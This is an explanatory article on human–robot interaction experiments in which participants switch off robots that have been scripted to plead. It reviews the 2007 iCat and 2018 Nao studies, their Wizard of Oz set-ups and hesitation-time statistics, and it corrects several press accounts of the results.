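# Experiments on switching off robots that object or plead

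## What a switch-off experiment is

A switch-off experiment is a laboratory study of how people treat a robot when it is time to turn it off. It belongs to human–robot interaction, a field that draws on engineering, psychology and design. One person spends a few minutes on an easy task with one robot. The experimenter then wants the robot off, or says that the person may switch it off, and the robot asks the person to leave it on. The researchers look at whether the plea changes what the person does and how long the person takes. In the main studies, the researchers wrote the plea in advance and a hidden experimenter triggered it, so it is not evidence that the robot wants anything.

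In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), the participant sits down with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that speaks and gestures, and plans a week with it by holding up cards for activities such as swimming or a concert. The robot then asks either-or questions, such as whether the participant prefers pizza or pasta. After about ten minutes, while the experimenter is out of the room, a voice from the loudspeakers explains that saving the data may take some time and that the participant can switch off the robot if they would like to. Nobody has mentioned this possibility before. The button is on the robot. For about half of the participants, the robot begs them not to switch it off and says that it is scared.

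### Origin and main studies

The model for these experiments is a scene in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The astronaut Dave Bowman shuts down HAL 9000, a computer that has killed almost the whole crew, by pulling out its memory modules. HAL argues, more and more like a child, and its speech slows until it is singing the song "Daisy Bell". *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) takes its title from the song and opens with the question of whether Bowman committed murder, if in self-defence, or just did necessary maintenance. The experiment also copied the scene in its apparatus, where the off switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as the participant turned it.

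In that 2007 experiment people played the code-breaking game Mastermind together with an iCat, a cat-like desktop robot 38 cm tall with a moving face, and the researchers varied how clever and how agreeable the robot was. Horstmann and colleagues varied whether the Nao objected or kept silent, and whether its earlier conversation was personal or strictly about the task. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told every participant beforehand to switch the Nao off after the task, and varied whether the participant worked as the robot's equal, as its superior or independently of it. Two related studies are *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019), which also looked at people's beliefs about mind and body, and *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), in which people turned off a robotic arm that did not object.

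The pressure on participants differs a good deal between the three main studies. In the 2007 iCat study, participants knew from their instruction sheet that they had to switch the robot off at the end, and the robot began begging when the order came over a walkie-talkie. Participants in the 2024 study also had a clear instruction, but the Nao spoke up only when they were about to carry it out. In both studies, leaving the robot on meant going against an instruction. In the 2018 study, participants were only offered the chance to switch the robot off, over loudspeakers, so leaving it on could simply mean declining the offer.

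### Two outcomes

The researchers record whether the person tries to switch the robot off and the hesitation time, which is the number of seconds that pass before the person acts.

Refusal and delay are separate outcomes, so an experiment can produce long delays without a single refusal. For example, a participant may hear the plea, look around for the experimenter, wait half a minute and then press the button. This person has done what the experimenter wanted, so a simple count of who switched the robot off would show no effect of the plea, even though it may well have caused the delay. Another participant may decide at once to leave the robot on, which is a refusal with hardly any delay.

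Each research group ran the clock differently:

| Study | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | the experimenter gives the order to switch off | the dial reaches the "off" position |
| Horstmann and colleagues, 2018 | the announcement ends or, if the robot objects, the objection ends | the participant first pushes the button (or the robot's hand or head) |
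| Őrsi and colleagues, 2024 | the plea ends | the participant starts to press the button, or tells the experimenter that they do not want to or do not know what to do |

The studies time participants differently, which matters when comparing their results. The 2007 study includes the robot's plea in the measured time, so a participant who politely hears it out takes longer but may not be in doubt. The 2018 and 2024 studies exclude the plea. Horstmann and colleagues also excluded everyone who left the robot on from their timing analysis, whereas Őrsi and colleagues included them.

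Researchers often use reaction times as a stand-in for things that are hard to observe directly, such as attention, but one behaviour can have several causes. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person who stands close to a robot, who may feel safe with it or may just be curious. A pause before pressing an off button is at least as ambiguous. It could come from pity, surprise, wanting to hear what the robot will say next, or not being sure how to shut down an unfamiliar robot. Hoffman and Zhao recommend combining what people do with what they report, and the switch-off studies partly follow this advice by using questionnaires, written explanations or interviews after the event.

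### The hidden experimenter and the cover story

In the three main studies, a member of the research team operated the robot from out of sight and controlled when it pleaded, while the participant took it to be acting on its own. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up, after the film in which a man hidden behind a curtain works the wizard's machinery. The method is common, according to *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024), a textbook whose first author also led the iCat study. It suits research where some ability, such as recognising speech, is almost good enough but might fail during a session. A human listener can do that part instead and keep the conversation flowing.

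The robot in an experiment has to behave consistently with every participant. If it improvised, one participant might hear a moving plea and the next a weak one, and researchers couldn't tell afterwards what had made the difference. The operator, or "wizard", therefore has to work within limits. In a 2007 experiment, a protocol fixed what the iCat robot would do in any given situation. In a 2018 experiment, the experimenter chose from dialogue the team had scripted.

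The method is still in everyday use, but it has drawbacks. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, compared three ways of operating a talking robot head during five-minute conversations. Silences were longest when the wizard had only a fixed camera view and an automatic transcript, and answered by triggering prewritten lines. Delivering a plea is easier than holding a conversation, because it is a single line at a moment the wizard can anticipate. But the robot's timing in the minutes before the plea could still affect how lifelike it seems when it pleads.

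The wizard must also stay hidden, and people are good at noticing signs of one. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes a pilot test in which participants seemed to work out that researchers might be controlling the robot, even though the team had masked the real key presses and mouse clicks with random ones. The team switched to a nearly silent remote control in the researcher's pocket, and after that none of the participants suspected anything. The iCat study and the 2018 Nao study put the wizard in a separate room. In the 2024 study, the experimenter sat with a laptop behind a mobile partition in the same room, which gave participants more chance to notice the control.

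A cover story explains anything that would otherwise look odd to participants. Horstmann and colleagues told participants that they were testing a new algorithm to improve the robot's interaction skills. They also said that the experimenter had to check a data transfer to a computer one floor up and could not see or hear the session, and that the cameras were there to record the robot's mistakes. They mentioned the off button only in passing, among several other functions of the robot, so that nobody would start thinking about it early. In the 2024 experiment, the experimenter stayed, and the explanation was that the robot must never be left alone. The 2007 cover story hid the purpose of the experiment, but it also made switching the robot off much more serious than pressing a standby button, even before the robot spoke. Participants were told that the game would help to develop the robot's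 personality, and that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever.

All of this is deception, and the textbook by Bartneck and colleagues tells researchers to reveal it to participants in a debriefing afterwards.

### Who meets which robot

All three main studies use a between-subjects design, in which each participant meets only one version of the situation. A within-subjects design, in which every participant goes through all the versions in turn, needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. But it hardly works here, because a plea that surprises someone the first time will not surprise them ten minutes later, and by then they also know what happens when the robot is switched off. Hoffman and Zhao advise using separate groups when researchers care about people's initial responses, which is clearly the case with an unexpected plea.

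Separate groups may differ from the start. For example, the soft-hearted participants could all end up with the pleading robot. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which version. In large enough groups, soft-heartedness, impatience and every other trait should then be spread about evenly, though small groups can still end up uneven by chance.

Researchers can test two factors at once. In the 2018 study, these were the style of the conversation and whether the robot pleaded. In the social interaction, the Nao joked and talked about itself; in the functional interaction, it was polite but spoke only about the task. Combining the two styles with the two endings gives four groups, which is why this is called a "two-by-two design". The final sample had 85 people, or about 21 per group.

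From the four groups the researchers can work out three comparisons. To see what the plea does, they set the two groups with an objecting robot against the two with a silent one. To see what the style does, they set the two social groups against the two functional ones. And they can check whether the plea matters more after one style than after the other. If $T$ is a group's average hesitation time, this last comparison is

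$$(T_{\text{social, plea}} - T_{\text{social, silent}}) - (T_{\text{functional, plea}} - T_{\text{functional, silent}})$$

and a result well away from zero means that the effect of the plea depends on the conversation before it. Statisticians call this an interaction effect (which has nothing to do with "interaction" in the sense of talking to a robot).

The iCat study also has a two-by-two design, varying the robot's intelligence and agreeableness. Every robot in the iCat and 2024 studies pleaded, so these studies can show what makes people respond more or less strongly to a plea, but not the effect of the plea itself. Of the three studies, only the 2018 one can measure that effect, because it included a robot that did not plead.

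### The media equation and perceived animacy

These experiments use switching off because it is routine with devices but not something people do to each other. The only human equivalents Horstmann and colleagues thought of were killing someone and putting someone to sleep. A participant who has just chatted with a robot can therefore draw on habits formed with machines or habits formed with people, which lead to different behavior.

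One reason researchers expect people's social habits to affect how they treat robots is the media equation. This theory, from a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, holds that people apply social rules to computers and other media as they do to people. A few cues are enough to trigger this response, such as language or a machine doing a job that people normally do. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* summarizes Reeves and Nass's view as being that people can easily tell a device from a human but have no other ready-made way of interacting with the device.

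The media equation predicts that people will be reluctant to switch off a robot, and more reluctant if it has behaved socially or said that it does not want to be switched off, because people consider it wrong to act against another person's will. In the iCat study, Bartneck and colleagues had a more specific rule in mind, that help should be returned. Reeves and Nass had found that people gave more help to a computer that had worked hard for them, so people should also be more reluctant to switch off a robot that has been useful to them in a game.

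The theory may be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is the research programme that grew out of the same work) points out that the original participants in the early 1990s used computers mostly for word processing and e-mail, so a computer with any social behaviour was a great novelty to them. If the effect depends on novelty, it should fade as people get used to the technology. But humanoid robots were still novel to the people in the Nao studies. None of the 2018 participants had ever switched off a Nao, and none of those in 2024 had any personal experience with humanoid robots.

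The other idea is perceived animacy, meaning how alive a robot seems to the person dealing with it. Even simple shapes on a screen can seem alive if they change course in certain ways or appear to avoid obstacles. The iCat study predicts that people who see the robot as a machine should have no problem switching it off once its owner allows it, while people who see it as alive should hesitate even with permission. Horstmann and colleagues add that an objection should itself make a robot seem more alive, because it suggests the robot has a will of its own.

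The media equation is easily confused with the idea that people see robots as alive. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* quotes Bartneck as saying that people see robots as "somewhat alive" and then calls this the media equation. But people can be polite to a machine out of habit without finding it at all alive. Both ideas predict more hesitation in a switch-off experiment, so a delay alone cannot distinguish them. An independent measure of how alive the robot seemed would help, but the early studies are weak on this point. Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation itself to measure the iCat's animacy, so explaining the hesitation by the animacy would be circular. Horstmann and colleagues gave participants an animacy questionnaire but used only the likeability ratings in their calculations.

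## The 2007 iCat study of intelligence and agreeableness

Bartneck and colleagues ran the earliest of the three main experiments, at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. They asked whether people take longer to switch off a robot if it behaves intelligently, and whether they do so if it is agreeable. The first question came from the observation that people grant rights more readily to more intelligent creatures. For example, there are laws to protect animals, but hardly anyone worries about bacteria. The second used "agreeable" as personality psychologists do, to describe people who are considerate and willing to compromise, while disagreeable people put themselves first.

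### Eight minutes of Mastermind

Participants read the instruction sheet in a waiting area, including its warning about the robot's memory and personality. The experimenter answered any questions and seated the participant at a laptop, with the iCat on the right and the dial on the left, before leaving the room.

In Mastermind, players try to guess a hidden sequence of colours, and after each guess they learn whether they have the right colours in the right places. The participant and the iCat played as a team for eight minutes. The robot suggested colours, and its ears lit up in the colour it was naming.

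A Mastermind-solving program worked out these suggestions, with high skill for some participants and low skill for others. It always took the participant's last move into account, so the robot seemed to be following the shared game even when its advice was poor. The researchers varied agreeableness through the robot's manner. The agreeable iCat asked whether it might make a suggestion, while the disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn. Bartneck gave examples in KAZU's radio story *No Mercy For Robots* (2013): "Oh, could I possibly make a suggestion now?" and "It's my turn now. Do this!"

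When the order to switch off came over the walkie-talkie, the iCat begged with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Turning a dial with a 300-degree range slowed the robot's speech. At "off" the robot fell silent and moved into a resting pose. Turning the dial back sped the voice up again.

The dial probably contributed little to the delays. Bartneck and colleagues timed the turning separately, and it took between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds on average in the four groups. Almost all of the hesitation came before participants started to turn the dial.

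### The participants

The researchers recruited 49 people, 33 men and 16 women, most of them connected with the university. Their average age was about 25, and each received five euros. The researchers excluded the first seven from the analysis because a software error had given them the same puzzle several times, so they could remember the solution. They excluded four more because of irregularities in the procedure (one had switched the robot off before being told to). That left 38 people, with eight in each of the two groups that had good suggestions and eleven in each of the two that had poor ones.

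### Everyone switched the robot off

All 38 participants turned the dial to "off", whereas some people in the 2018 Nao study left the robot on. Zero refusals among 38 people is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%. Some participants also hesitated. Bartneck told KAZU that people apologised to the robot and explained that they had to switch it off, but then still held off. One woman said "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" and still did not do it right away.

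Some press accounts make the experiment sound more coercive than it was. Popular Science says that an observing scientist forced all the participants to turn the robot off. KAZU's story describes a scientific authority figure modelled on the one in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter urged people to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks. In fact, the experimenter was not in the room, and Bartneck and colleagues write that they neither forced participants nor encouraged them further, and that participants could follow the robot's suggestion and leave it on. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* correctly reports that participants received no additional instruction once the robot started begging.

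The confusion may come from a companion experiment by the same laboratory, described in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave 25 students a hammer and told them to kill a small crawling robot that followed a flashlight. If a student hesitated, the experimenter repeated that it was absolutely necessary, and gave up only after three refusals in a row. The iCat participants had their instruction sheet and a single order from another room, and nobody pressed them after that.

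### How long people hesitated

The hesitation times, in seconds from the order to the moment the dial reached "off", were as follows:

| Robot's suggestions | Robot's manner | People | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Insistent | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Good | Insistent | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Poor | Polite | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Good | Polite | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 |

The best-known result is that people hesitated almost three times as long with the clever, polite robot as with the incompetent, insistent one. Because those robots differed in both advice and manner, the ratio alone cannot show which made the difference. To separate the two effects, the researchers used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of times within them.

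Both factors had a significant effect. Politeness added about 12.6 seconds, averaged over good and poor advice ($F(1,34) = 6.5$, $p = .015$). Good advice added about 10.1 seconds, averaged over the two manners ($F(1,34) = 4.2$, $p = .048$). The $p$ value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when $p$ is below .05, so the effect of intelligence was only just significant.

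Bartneck and colleagues found no significant interaction between the robot's intelligence and its agreeableness, and their published means and standard deviations give $F \approx 1.8$ and $p \approx .18$ for it. Politeness went with 19 extra seconds when the robot's advice was good and only 6 when it was poor, but the difference of about 13 seconds has a 95% interval from about −7 to 33. A sample of 38 people is too small to tell whether the two effects simply add up or interact. Bartneck and colleagues write that intelligence had a strong effect "in particular if the robot acted agreeable", but their own test does not confirm this pattern in the averages.

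The same problem affects the 34.5 seconds. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible values for the average that a much larger group of similar people would produce. Its width depends on the standard deviation, on the number of people and on a multiplier, which for eight people is 2.365:

$$34.5 \pm 2.365 \times \frac{23.1}{\sqrt{8}} = 34.5 \pm 19.3$$

The interval around the 35-second average for switching off the nice, helpful robot runs from about 15 to 54 seconds, so the true average could easily be half or one and a half times that long. The lower end of the interval is about the average for the clever but insistent robot.

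The uneven spread of the times is a further reason for caution. In the group with the polite but incompetent robot, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. Times cannot be negative, so a few people in that group must have taken far longer than the rest. A standard analysis of variance also requires a similar spread in every group, but here the standard deviations range from 6 to 23 seconds. Redoing the two comparisons from the published figures without assuming equal spread gives a $p$ value of about .03 for politeness and about .07 for intelligence, so the intelligence effect is no longer significant. Bartneck and colleagues analysed the iCat times in plain seconds, although for the hammer experiment they converted their measurements to logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

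The researchers acknowledged that the number of people per group was "not particularly high" and advised readers to treat the results with great care. They were less careful in their conclusion, which recommends that designers make robots intelligent and agreeable so that people will see them as alive.

Questionnaire ratings show that participants noticed the quality of the advice. They rated the robot's intelligence in the game at about 5.4 when its suggestions were good and at 2.5 to 2.9 when they were poor. There is no comparable check that they found the polite robot more agreeable. Participants liked playing with the incompetent robot more than with the clever one, yet they switched it off sooner, which counts against the idea that people put off ending something they were enjoying.

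### A plea in every session

The main limit of the experiment is that, with no silent iCat for comparison, it cannot show what the begging does.

The quickest group took 11.8 seconds on average, during which participants had to take in the order, put the game aside, find the dial and turn it. If they would have needed 12 seconds with a silent iCat, the plea made no difference, but if they would have needed four, it roughly tripled the time. The data are compatible with both possibilities because nobody switched off a silent iCat. KAZU's story implicitly compares the delay with the time readers need to switch off a stereo, but participants had just played a game with the iCat and had read the experimenter's warning that switching it off would destroy its personality. Because every participant read that warning, some of the hesitation may be due to it and not to anything the robot said.

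The hesitation times are even harder to interpret because they include time participants spent arguing with the robot. People may be more inclined to answer a robot that has been polite to them, so politeness could lengthen the measured hesitation without making anyone less willing to turn the dial.

### From returning a favour to being alive

Bartneck and colleagues explain their results by reciprocity, the rule that people should return favours. Evidence that people follow this rule with machines comes from experiments such as the one in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997). In that experiment, 76 people used a computer that gave them either very useful or mediocre information. They could then help a computer by comparing colours for it, for as long as they liked. Half did this on the same computer and half on an identical one. Among those who had received very useful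 information, people who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, and those who moved made 5.9.

That argument depends on the second computer. If good service had only put people in a generous mood, they should have helped both computers equally, so the extra help for the one that had done the work looks like a returned favour. The iCat experiment has no such control, because everyone switched off the same robot they had played with. The longer delays after good advice could reflect gratitude, but people might also have been curious about an impressive machine or reluctant to destroy something useful.

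The reciprocity finding may not be robust. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of the experiment with a newer computer and analysed data from 54 students. Students who had worked with a helpful computer did not do significantly more favours for it than those whose computer had been unhelpful. This study was also small and was not an exact repetition, but it compared helpful with unhelpful machines, much as the iCat study did.

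The paper infers from this reciprocity that participants must have seen the robot as somewhat alive. They hesitated longer to switch it off after it had helped them. According to the paper, sparing the robot can only be a way of returning its help if switching it off is bad for it, which is only possible if the robot is to some degree alive.

This does not fit well with the research it builds on. Fogg and Nass's participants returned favours to a desktop computer by comparing colours for it, which does not require believing that it is alive. Nass and Moon reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned their help, and concluded that anthropomorphism (treating a thing as human because one believes it has human qualities) cannot explain the results. If that is right, participants in the iCat study could feel they owed the robot something without thinking of it as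 alive.

The argument is also circular, because the study used hesitation to measure animacy and none of the reported questionnaire results concern how alive the robot seemed. Whichever robot people were slowest to switch off would have counted as the most alive. If people had hesitated longest over the insistent iCat because they found it intimidating, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that rudeness makes a robot seem more alive.

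The researchers recognised a version of this problem in the hammer experiment. Participants hit the more intelligent robot less often, but that could be because it looked more expensive. The researchers compared this to people being more careful with a Fabergé egg than with a chocolate one. They thought that concern about taking a life would normally come before concern about money, but conceded that they would need a separate measure of animacy to know which concern explained the result. The same objection applies to the iCat, since a program that plays Mastermind well is a greater loss than one that plays badly, and participants believed they were about to erase it permanently.

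Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, argue that observing people's behaviour is still more reliable than asking them questions, partly because people may adjust their answers to what seems socially acceptable. For example, an adult might well be embarrassed to tick a box near "alive" for a plastic cat. But Bartneck and his colleagues add that not every state of mind shows in behaviour.

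### The same dial in Kyoto

A later experiment in Japan combined the hesitation time with a questionnaire about animacy. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues first reported it in *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment* (2007) and gave a fuller account in *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (2009). They kept the Mastermind game, the warning about memory and personality, the begging and the dial that slowed the voice, but replaced the order over the walkie-talkie with an alarm clock. This time they varied the robot's body. The iCat played with 27 people, and Robovie II, a robot 114 cm tall with a head and movable arms, played with 35. Both robots gave good advice.

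Afterwards the participants rated their robot on six seven-point scales, such as dead–alive, mechanical–organic and inert–interactive, which were averaged into an animacy score. Neither animacy ($p = .20$) nor hesitation ($p = .48$) differed significantly between the two robots. The analysis included the times of all 62 participants, which implies that everyone again turned the dial to "off", and Bartneck and colleagues remark that they never had to force anyone.

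More importantly, hesitation in the 2007 study did not correlate significantly with how intelligent or how alive people rated their robot. The two ratings did correlate with each other, at .56. With 62 participants, a correlation of about .25 would have been significant, so the correlation between hesitation and animacy was weaker than that. A sample of this size could still have missed a modest connection, but if hesitation were a good measure of how alive a robot seems, it should have tracked the ratings much more closely.

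Bartneck and colleagues instead suggested that a robot's behaviour may matter more than its body for how alive it seems, because changing the quality of the advice had affected hesitation in Eindhoven, while changing the body had not done so in Kyoto. They were again using hesitation as a measure of animacy, although the two did not correlate in the Kyoto experiment. Their comparison also relies on the Eindhoven effect of intelligence, which the Kyoto experiment could not test because neither robot gave poor advice. They planned to add a version with poor advice in Japan.

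## The 2018 Nao study with and without an objection

The iCat robots in Eindhoven and Kyoto all begged, so nobody could tell how much of the delay came from the begging. Horstmann and colleagues, most of them at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, tested this effect with a Nao robot that pleaded with only about half of the participants.

The researchers expected both the plea and a sociable conversation beforehand to make more people leave the robot on, and to make the rest take longer to switch it off. They expected the strongest reaction when a sociable robot pleaded, because it would already have spent ten minutes talking about its likes and experiences, which might make a sudden statement of fear easier to believe. The results supported the predictions about the plea but not those about sociability, and for hesitation the effect of sociability was the opposite of what they had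 predicted.

### Two tasks and two ways of talking

The researchers excluded four of the 89 participants because of technical problems. The remaining 85 were 56 women and 29 men, with an average age of just under 23. All but three were students, mostly on technical degree courses. Participants received money or course credits.

The experimenter briefly introduced the Nao and explained how to switch it off. The button must be held down to shut the robot off, because a single press only makes it give a brief status report. Many participants later got this wrong.

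The weekly schedule of seven activities and the game of sixteen either-or questions each took about five minutes. Between the two, the participant rang a bell and rated the robot on a computer when a voice from the loudspeakers asked.

All participants did the same tasks, but the robot's replies differed between the social and functional interactions. If a participant preferred pizza to pasta, the Nao in the social interaction agreed that pizza was great and added, "One time I ate a pizza as big as me." In the functional interaction it replied, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue." The social Nao also mentioned that its birthday was on Saturday, referred to earlier parts of the conversation, and said before the break that it was looking forward to continuing. The functional Nao kept count of how many questions the participant had answered.

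Horstmann and colleagues took these devices, such as talking about oneself, joking and marking an absence with a few warm words, from research on how people become close. They used all of them together, so the experiment can only test their combined effect. A difference between the two styles could come from the jokes, the invented biography or the warmer wording.

The functional robot was also much more than an appliance. It was polite, spoke in full sentences and gestured, and the researchers describe the robot as a social agent in both versions. Their experiment therefore compares two talking humanoid robots, one chatty and one businesslike, and this contrast may be too weak to reveal any difference between switching off a companion and switching off a tool.

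### The offer and the plea

When the participant rang the bell at the end of the game, the announcement about saving the data ended with "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

For 42 participants, nothing more happened. For the other 43, the Nao called out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared "that it will not brighten up again". Several participants took this to mean it was afraid of the dark.

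The Nao pleaded directly after the announcement, before most people could have decided whether to switch it off. Everyone in the objection group heard the plea, including anyone who might have left the robot on anyway. The Next Web's *Study* (2018) mistakenly reports that the robot protested when the participant pressed the off button. A protest at that point would have interrupted something the person had already decided to do.

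The plea combined a protest, a request and a statement of fear, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It also does not separate the effect of the plea from that of speech in general, because the other robot said nothing. Some people might also have paused if the robot had unexpectedly commented on the weather.

After a couple of minutes the experimenter came back, handed out the last questionnaires and then revealed the real purpose of the study.

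### Thirteen people and one person

Of the 43 participants who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on (30%). Of the 42 who did not, one did (2%).

The researchers checked the video recordings for whether each participant tried to switch the robot off, whether or not they succeeded. This was a sensible rule, because the Nao was awkward to operate. Of the 71 people who tried, 36 needed only one attempt, 27 needed two or three, and eight needed between four and seven. Eleven needed help from the experimenter, who offered it only to people who were obviously trying. If the researchers had only checked whether the robot was off at the end, they would have mistaken some people who struggled to switch it off for people who chose to leave it on.

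The researchers analyzed the decision with a loglinear analysis, a method for counts sorted in several ways, here by conversation style, by plea and by what the participant did. It compares the actual counts with those expected if a given factor had no effect on the decision. If the plea had made no difference, the 14 people who left the robot on should have split about evenly between the groups with and without the plea. The actual split was 13 to 1, which is very unlikely to be chance ($\chi^2(1) = 14.01$, $p < .001$).

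This is the study's most solid result. Participants were randomly assigned to hear the plea or not, everyone received an identically worded offer to switch the robot off, and almost everyone who heard no plea did so. In this set-up, the plea is the only good explanation for why the share of people who left the robot on was 28 percentage points higher among those who heard it.

Conversation style had no significant effect on the decision ($\chi^2(1) = 1.38$, $p = .24$), and there was no sign that the plea worked better after one style than the other ($\chi^2(1) = 0.54$, $p = .46$). Electronics360's *Would You Switch Off a Robot That Begs For Its ‘Life’?* (2018) reports that, among those who heard the plea, eight left the robot on after a functional interaction and five after a social one. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* gives the group sizes as 22 and 21, so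 the rates are 36% and 24%. The one person who left the robot on without hearing a plea had also had a functional interaction.

A gap of three people is very weak evidence that style mattered. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives $p \approx .51$, so if style had no influence, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time. But the study could not have ruled out an influence either, and it would probably have missed any effect that was not very large. With five of 21 in the social group leaving the robot on, 13 of the 22 in the functional group would have had to do so for the difference to be significant on the same test.

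Press reports got this comparison wrong in both directions. Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* says participants were "much more likely to comply" after a social conversation. The counts lean the other way, as The Register, The Next Web and Futurism's *Humanoid Robots Can Manipulate Our Emotions When We Least Expect It* correctly report, but all three present the gap as a real effect, and The Register concludes that being sociable was a disadvantage for the robot. The data support neither version. The confusion is understandable because conversation style did affect how long people hesitated, and taking longer to switch the robot off is easily confused with being less likely to do so.

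Oberlender and Erel wrongly summarise the 2018 study as showing that participants attributed more human-like traits to the robot when it protested. The paper reports no such result, because the 2018 researchers left their questionnaires on human-likeness and animacy out of the calculations. Its discussion only suggests that the plea worked by making the robot seem more human-like and alive.

### Seconds before the first press

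For participants who switched the robot off, the researchers measured the time from the end of the announcement or plea to the first push of the button. They did not count fumbling after that push, which is important because half of the people failed to switch the robot off at the first attempt.

Horstmann and colleagues consider it a strength that the clock did not run during the plea. This also makes the measure slightly conservative, because people in the plea groups could think about the offer while the Nao was speaking, and that time was not counted.

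Two people besides the 14 who left the robot on have no time in the analysis. One had not understood the announcement, and the other had completely forgotten how to switch the robot off. That leaves 69. The paper's averages and test statistics fit together only if these 69 divide among the four groups as follows:

| Conversation | Robot at the end | People timed | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation |
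|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Pleads | 16 | 6.19 | 4.61 |
| Social | Silent | 21 | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Functional | Pleads | 14 | 14.36 | 15.39 |
| Functional | Silent | 18 | 4.28 | 2.49 |

In the two groups where the robot did not object, people took about four or five seconds to switch it off, including the time to understand the offer, find the button and reach for it. The robot's style made no detectable difference to this time ($p = .75$), even though the sociable robot had just told people about its birthday.

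The plea roughly doubled the average time people took to switch off the robot, from 4.69 to 10.00 seconds, and this main effect was significant ($F(1,65) = 9.59$, $p = .003$). Futurism reported that people took three times as long, which is roughly right for the functional groups but not for the participants as a whole.

Style had a significant main effect too ($F(1,65) = 4.17$, $p = .045$), but in the opposite direction to the prediction. People took 8.69 seconds on average after a functional interaction and 5.54 after a social one. Nearly all of this difference comes from a single group, as the comparison of comparisons set out earlier makes plain:

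$$(6.19 - 5.05) - (14.36 - 4.28) = 1.14 - 10.08 = -8.94$$

People who heard the plea took about one second longer to switch off the robot after a social interaction, and about ten seconds longer after a functional one. The researchers had predicted that the plea would add more time after the social interaction. The interaction effect was significant ($F(1,65) = 6.09$, $p = .016$), and so was the difference between the two groups that heard the plea ($p = .004$). The researchers conclude that the plea delayed people only after a functional interaction. They suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

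The 14-second average comes from only 14 people, and the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A few of them must therefore have waited much longer than the others, and the typical person in the group probably pressed the button well before 14 seconds. Waiting times varied far less in the other three groups. The largest of the four standard deviations is seven times the smallest, a larger ratio than in the iCat study.

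Redoing the tests from the published averages without assuming equal spread gives $p \approx .02$ for the plea, $.06$ for the interaction effect and $.11$ for style. The delay after a plea remains statistically significant, but the study's surprising finding, that a plea delays people more if the robot has been businesslike, becomes a plausible hint that needs to be tested again with more people. The researchers published their complete data set with the paper, so anyone can check how much the results depend on a handful of slow participants.

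The timing analysis covers only people who pressed the button, and the plea affected who did, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups being compared are alike. Five people in one plea group and eight in the other left the robot on, while everyone in the groups without a plea switched it off. If these 13 were the people most troubled by the plea, the measured delay understates its effect. They may instead have decided quickly, in which case including them would have lowered the average. The design cannot distinguish these possibilities because people who never pressed the button have no pressing time.

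### Liking the robot

The researchers had a theory about how a sociable conversation would work. It would make people like the robot more, and people who liked the robot more would hesitate longer and feel more stress afterwards. They tested both chains with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a middle step. The estimate multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

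Here $a$ is how much the conversation style changes liking, and $b$ is how much the outcome changes with liking among people who had the same style of conversation. If either number is close to zero, conversation style has little effect on the outcome through liking.

After the switching-off situation, participants rated how much they liked the robot on five-point scales such as unpleasant to pleasant and awful to nice. The estimated indirect effect on hesitation was about half a second, with an interval from −3.3 to 0.4 seconds, so the data are compatible with no effect.

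The researchers' conclusion that liking the robot plays no part in how people treat it when switching it off goes too far. The test covered hesitation time, not the decision to leave the robot on, and the times excluded people who left it on. Almost everyone also liked the Nao a great deal, with an average score of 4.47 out of 5, which left little variation in liking to compare with hesitation time.

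The social interaction did, however, have an indirect effect on stress. People liked the robot better after a social interaction, and people who liked it better reported more stress. Participants rated statements such as "I am tense" on a scale from 1 to 4, and the indirect effect was 0.083 points, with an interval from 0.022 to 0.200 that excludes zero. The effect is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the stress scores. Stress was also low in general, with an average of 1.74, and far below the strain that Milgram's participants showed.

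Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people had formed something like an affectionate bond with the sociable robot, so switching it off upset them a little. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment randomly assigned the conversation style, not how much people liked the robot. People who warm to robots easily may also get tense easily in a laboratory. Participants also gave their ratings after the event, so switching the robot off or leaving it on could have affected how much they liked it.

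The people who waited longest before switching off the robot had met the one that people liked less. The robot that people liked more was associated with slightly more stress but not with longer delays. If the result is right, a long pause is a poor guide to how bad someone feels about pressing the button.
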